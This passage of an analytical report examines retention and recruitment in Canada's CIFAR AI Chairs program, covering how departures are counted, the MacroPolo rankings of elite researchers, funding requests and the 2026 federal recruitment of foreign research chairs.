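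CIFAR renewed Clune's chair in May 2026. By then he had co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup trying to build AI that can improve itself. Hemmadi reported that investors valued it at US$4 billion in its first funding round. CIFAR's July 2026 list has DeepMind beside his name but not the startup.

Clune can reasonably be counted as retained. He is still a professor at a Canadian university, and the Vector Institute and CIFAR renewed his award. The program's rules also allow company work. If Canada made professors choose between a chair and a startup, some would choose the startup, and their students would lose a supervisor altogether.

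The case against is that a university may get less from a professor whose main effort is elsewhere. A startup of that size can take up most of a founder's time, leaving less for students and for research that others can use. If the company does its work abroad, Canada may lose much of the benefit even though the professor keeps a title there, and the public would be paying for the chair partly because of the professor's reputation.

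No published account shows how Clune divides his time, so the evidence does not support calling him even a partial departure. He should count as retained, with the company role noted beside his name. Richard Sutton was a clearer case of partial departure because he worked "majority time" for DeepMind in 2021, though he did so in Edmonton.

The choice of rule matters more for people who have already moved. If any Canadian title counts as staying, Hadfield is still retained in November 2026, more than two years after she joined Johns Hopkins, and Pitassi would have counted as retained for about four years after joining Columbia. A rule based on the main employer counts both as departures from the date of the new job, and still allows for a professor to return from temporary leave.

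## Recruitment from abroad and the competition for researchers

Canadian universities kept hiring from abroad while some chairholders were leaving. Recent examples come from the May 2026 round of chairs. Hemmadi reported that the University of Alberta had recruited the programmer Jocelyn Chen and the cognitive scientist Erin Grant from New York University. The biologist Russell Dinnage came to Alberta from Florida International University.

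These are three of the 34 people CIFAR named as new chairs between April 2025 and May 2026. They are new to the program but may have taught in Canada for years. CIFAR's announcements give each person's current university but not the previous one, so they don't show how many of the 34 came from another country.

Hemmadi did not report what posts Chen, Grant and Dinnage had held. An established professor who gives up a permanent job abroad has chosen Canada over a secure alternative, while someone taking a first faculty job may have had fewer options and may move again once other universities notice their work. Marzyeh Ghassemi, for example, stayed in Toronto for only three years. CIFAR would count both kinds of hire as recruited.

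Some earlier recruits have stayed. Eilif Muller of the Université de Montréal, whose chair CIFAR renewed in October 2025, told Brooks that the program had helped him make connections "since I moved to Canada".

According to Amii's *Canada builds on its AI research strength with $24M investment* (2026), 20 of the 22 new chairs in May 2026 were at the Edmonton institute, which had just finished its AI+X cluster hire recruitment drive. Cam Linke, who runs Amii, had told Hemmadi that its recent recruitment focused on researchers outside computer science who could bring AI to their own fields. Dinnage fits that description. A biologist who uses AI adds to Canadian research but doesn't directly replace a machine learning specialist such as Richard Zemel.

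The government's total for foreign recruits is hard to trust. ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a set of briefing notes for the AI minister, lists over 50 "leading international researchers recruited to Canada" as chairs since 2017. But ISED had already counted 55 recruited chairs by March 2021, so either it had not updated the figure or the program had recruited very few people in more than four years. The older count could also include people who had trained in Canada, so some of the 50 may not have come from abroad.

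### Canada's share of elite researchers

Canada could recruit steadily and still fall behind other countries. In its second evaluation, ISED cited a ranking by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, which estimated that 10 per cent of the world's most elite AI researchers worked in Canada in 2019. Only the United States had more. By 2022 Canada's share had fallen to 3 per cent, and the country ranked sixth.

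Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests*, explains how MacroPolo, a branch of the institute, made these estimates. MacroPolo looked at who wrote the papers presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and called researchers "most elite" if the conference had selected their work for an oral presentation. The ranking therefore depends on a small number of papers at one conference. A Toronto professor who had a paper selected for a talk in 2019 but not in 2022 would drop out of the elite group even if they hadn't changed jobs. The ranking can also include students and company researchers, so it doesn't track chairholders.

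ISED describes the elite group as the top 0.5 per cent of researchers, while Hemmadi puts it at "two per cent or so". If NeurIPS chose a larger share of papers for talks in 2022 than in 2019, the elite group was broader in 2022, which could explain part of Canada's drop.

Canada's share can also fall without anyone leaving. If 10 of 100 elite researchers work in Canada and other countries add 100 more, Canada's share drops from 10 to 5 per cent even if all 10 stay. ISED offered this explanation, writing that Canada had kept adding AI researchers but other countries had added them faster. But the elite group would have had to more than triple for growth elsewhere to account for the whole drop from 10 to 3 per cent.

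Elissa Strome of CIFAR told Hemmadi that the data mainly showed the rise of China, whose share grew from almost nothing to 12 per cent. Part of that rise may reflect a change in how many Chinese researchers took part in NeurIPS. Strome said the results might give only a partial picture, but also that "we can't let up in our efforts to both recruit and retain talent".

China's rise explains only a little of Canada's fall. If China had taken its 12 points from the other countries in proportion to their shares of the ranking, Canada would have gone from 10 per cent to about 9. By the same calculation, the United States would have gone from 65 per cent to 57, which is exactly what MacroPolo found. Most of Canada's drop must have other causes, such as growth in other countries, fewer Canadian papers chosen for talks, or researchers leaving Canada.

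MacroPolo also reported where elite researchers who did their graduate studies in Canada were working. In 2019, half were still in Canada and a quarter were in the United States. In 2022, 37.5 per cent were in Canada and 43.8 per cent were in the United States. New researchers trained in China can't lower the Canadian percentage, so these figures are better evidence of a loss than the ranking.

The figure may rest on very few people, however. The 2022 percentages match 6 and 7 people out of 16. If the group was that small, the share would have returned to half if two more of them had worked in Canada. The figure also describes where people work after graduate school, while the chairs go to professors.

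Canada was still a small net importer of elite researchers by another of MacroPolo's measures. In 2022, 3 per cent of all elite researchers were in Canada, while 2 per cent had taken their undergraduate degrees there.

These numbers are four years old and predate most of the recent competition for AI researchers, but ISED still used them in an evaluation that covers the period to March 2025. It also reported that Canada ranked second in the world for AI papers per person in 2024. That ranking measures how much researchers in Canada publish, and a country can publish a great deal while losing some of its best-known researchers.

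### The request for more money

In July 2025, CIFAR and the three institutes wrote to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asking for more money for the chairs. The letter became public in January 2026, after journalists obtained it through access-to-information requests. paNOW's *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* (2026) reports that the organisations described an "unprecedented global war for AI talent" and warned that Canada would be unable to recruit more researchers through the program after 31 March 2026. Academics start looking for jobs 9 to 12 months ahead, so the organisations argued that doubts about funding were already affecting decisions for the next academic year.

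They asked for $186 million over ten years to extend the chairs to 2036, as part of a $434 million proposal. According to Hemmadi, the rest was $108 million for commercialization programs, $75 million for a fund to invest in scientists' startups, and $65 million for running the strategy.

The organisations cited departures to xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT to support their case. They had good reason to emphasise losses, since they were asking for money to prevent more. Neither news report gives the total number of departures or compares it with earlier years. The examples show that foreign employers had hired some chairholders, but not that departures were increasing.

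The letter also praised the program, stating that the chairs had the third-highest impact per researcher of any AI research group in the world, behind Google and the Max Planck institutes in Germany. Strome later attributed the ranking to CIFAR's own data in BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent*.

The ranking may be right, but it doesn't measure retention, because an average covers only the people in the group when it is calculated. If ten chairholders with average records left, the average would not change. CIFAR also selects chairs partly for their research records, so a high score partly reflects whom it chose. By May 2026 the claim no longer included the words "per researcher". Davidson called the chairs "collectively" the third-highest-impact group, which could make readers think the ranking measures the group's total output.

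The government left the request out of its November 2025 budget. It proposed $1 billion over 13 years to recruit researchers from abroad, but assigned the money to the federal granting councils, which fund university research in all fields. Solomon's office said it would consider the chairs as part of a new AI strategy. Strome told Hemmadi in May that discussions about the strategy had kept the program going, and that it would have been in trouble without them.

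That month CIFAR committed its last $24 million, to 22 new chairs and 20 renewals. (BetaKit reversed the two numbers, but CIFAR's list of names is clear.) CIFAR was still naming new chairs almost two months after the date in the July warning, although the universities may have hired these people earlier. The money did little for recruitment in Montreal and Toronto, where Mila received five renewals and no new chairs, and the Vector Institute received two new chairs.

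The government responded to the request in June 2026 with a new strategy, AI for All. It promised to increase the number of chairs from 143 to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. It also promised AI professionals faster entry to Canada and an easier path to permanent residency, which could matter to recruits moving with their families.

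Reports differ on the size of the expansion. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, wrote that the government had pledged money for roughly 70 more appointments, but growing from 143 chairs to nearly 200 would take only about 55. The other 15 or so might replace chairs that end, which would mean the government is already planning for exits. McLauchlan gave amounts for commercialization and AI safety research but not for the chairs, so it is unclear whether the new awards will be larger than recent ones.

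CIFAR has since appointed six more chairs. They include Eva Portelance, an assistant professor at the business school HEC Montréal (HEC Montréal, *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance*, 2026), and David Meger and AJung Moon of McGill University (McGill University, *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). A fourth is probably Peter West of the University of British Columbia, which announced his chair in October (UBC Computer Science, *Dr. Peter West named Canada CIFAR AI Chair*, 2026). If nobody has left since May, the program now has 149 chairs.

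Meger and Moon were already associate professors at McGill. Their chairs may help keep them in Canada but did not bring them there. The number of chairs could therefore grow to nearly 200, as promised, with far fewer than 55 people moving to the country.

### The recruits of August 2026

The largest recent group of foreign recruits came through the Eddie Goldenberg Research Chairs, a separate program that covers all fields of research. On 27 August 2026, the Government of Canada (2026) announced $504 million over eight years for the 64 chairs and more than $37 million to help universities recruit 63 early-career researchers. Of the 64 chairholders, 48 came from the United States, according to *Canada poaches 64 global scholars in bid to bolster domestic talent pipeline* (Nichols, 2026).

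These awards average about $984,000 a year, more than eight times the average in CIFAR's May round. The Canadian Press' *Canada recruits dozens of foreign scientists, researchers, poaching many from U.S* (2026) reports that the four best-paid recruits will each receive $1.5 million a year and that all four came from American institutions.

Few of the 64 are primarily AI researchers. University Affairs' *Ottawa announces 64 new research chairs in international talent attraction strategy* lists every chair, and five of the chair titles mention AI. For example, Tanya Berger-Wolf will hold a chair in AI for nature at the University of Toronto, and Aram Amassian will hold one in the use of AI to discover semiconductors at Polytechnique Montréal. Some chairholders whose titles don't mention AI also use or study it. McGill University (2026) describes Chloé Arson, an engineer from Cornell University,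 as using AI to explore underground, and says the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman contributes to work on AI governance. At least seven of the 64 therefore use or study AI, most of them within another discipline.

Canada can't credit these hires to the CIFAR chairs, because the money comes from a separate $1.7 billion initiative and the recruits did not need a nomination from Amii, Mila or Vector. The AI community that CIFAR helped build may have made Canada more attractive to a few of them, but the recruits who spoke to University Affairs gave other reasons. Several cited the size and length of the awards. Arson said the political and scientific climate in the United States had been a motive, and that no large-scale funding was available there for projects like hers.

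Ghassemi also mentioned the political climate when explaining her move to Toronto in 2018, but she later left. The new chairs will not start work until July 2027, so it will take years to learn whether they stay longer than she did.
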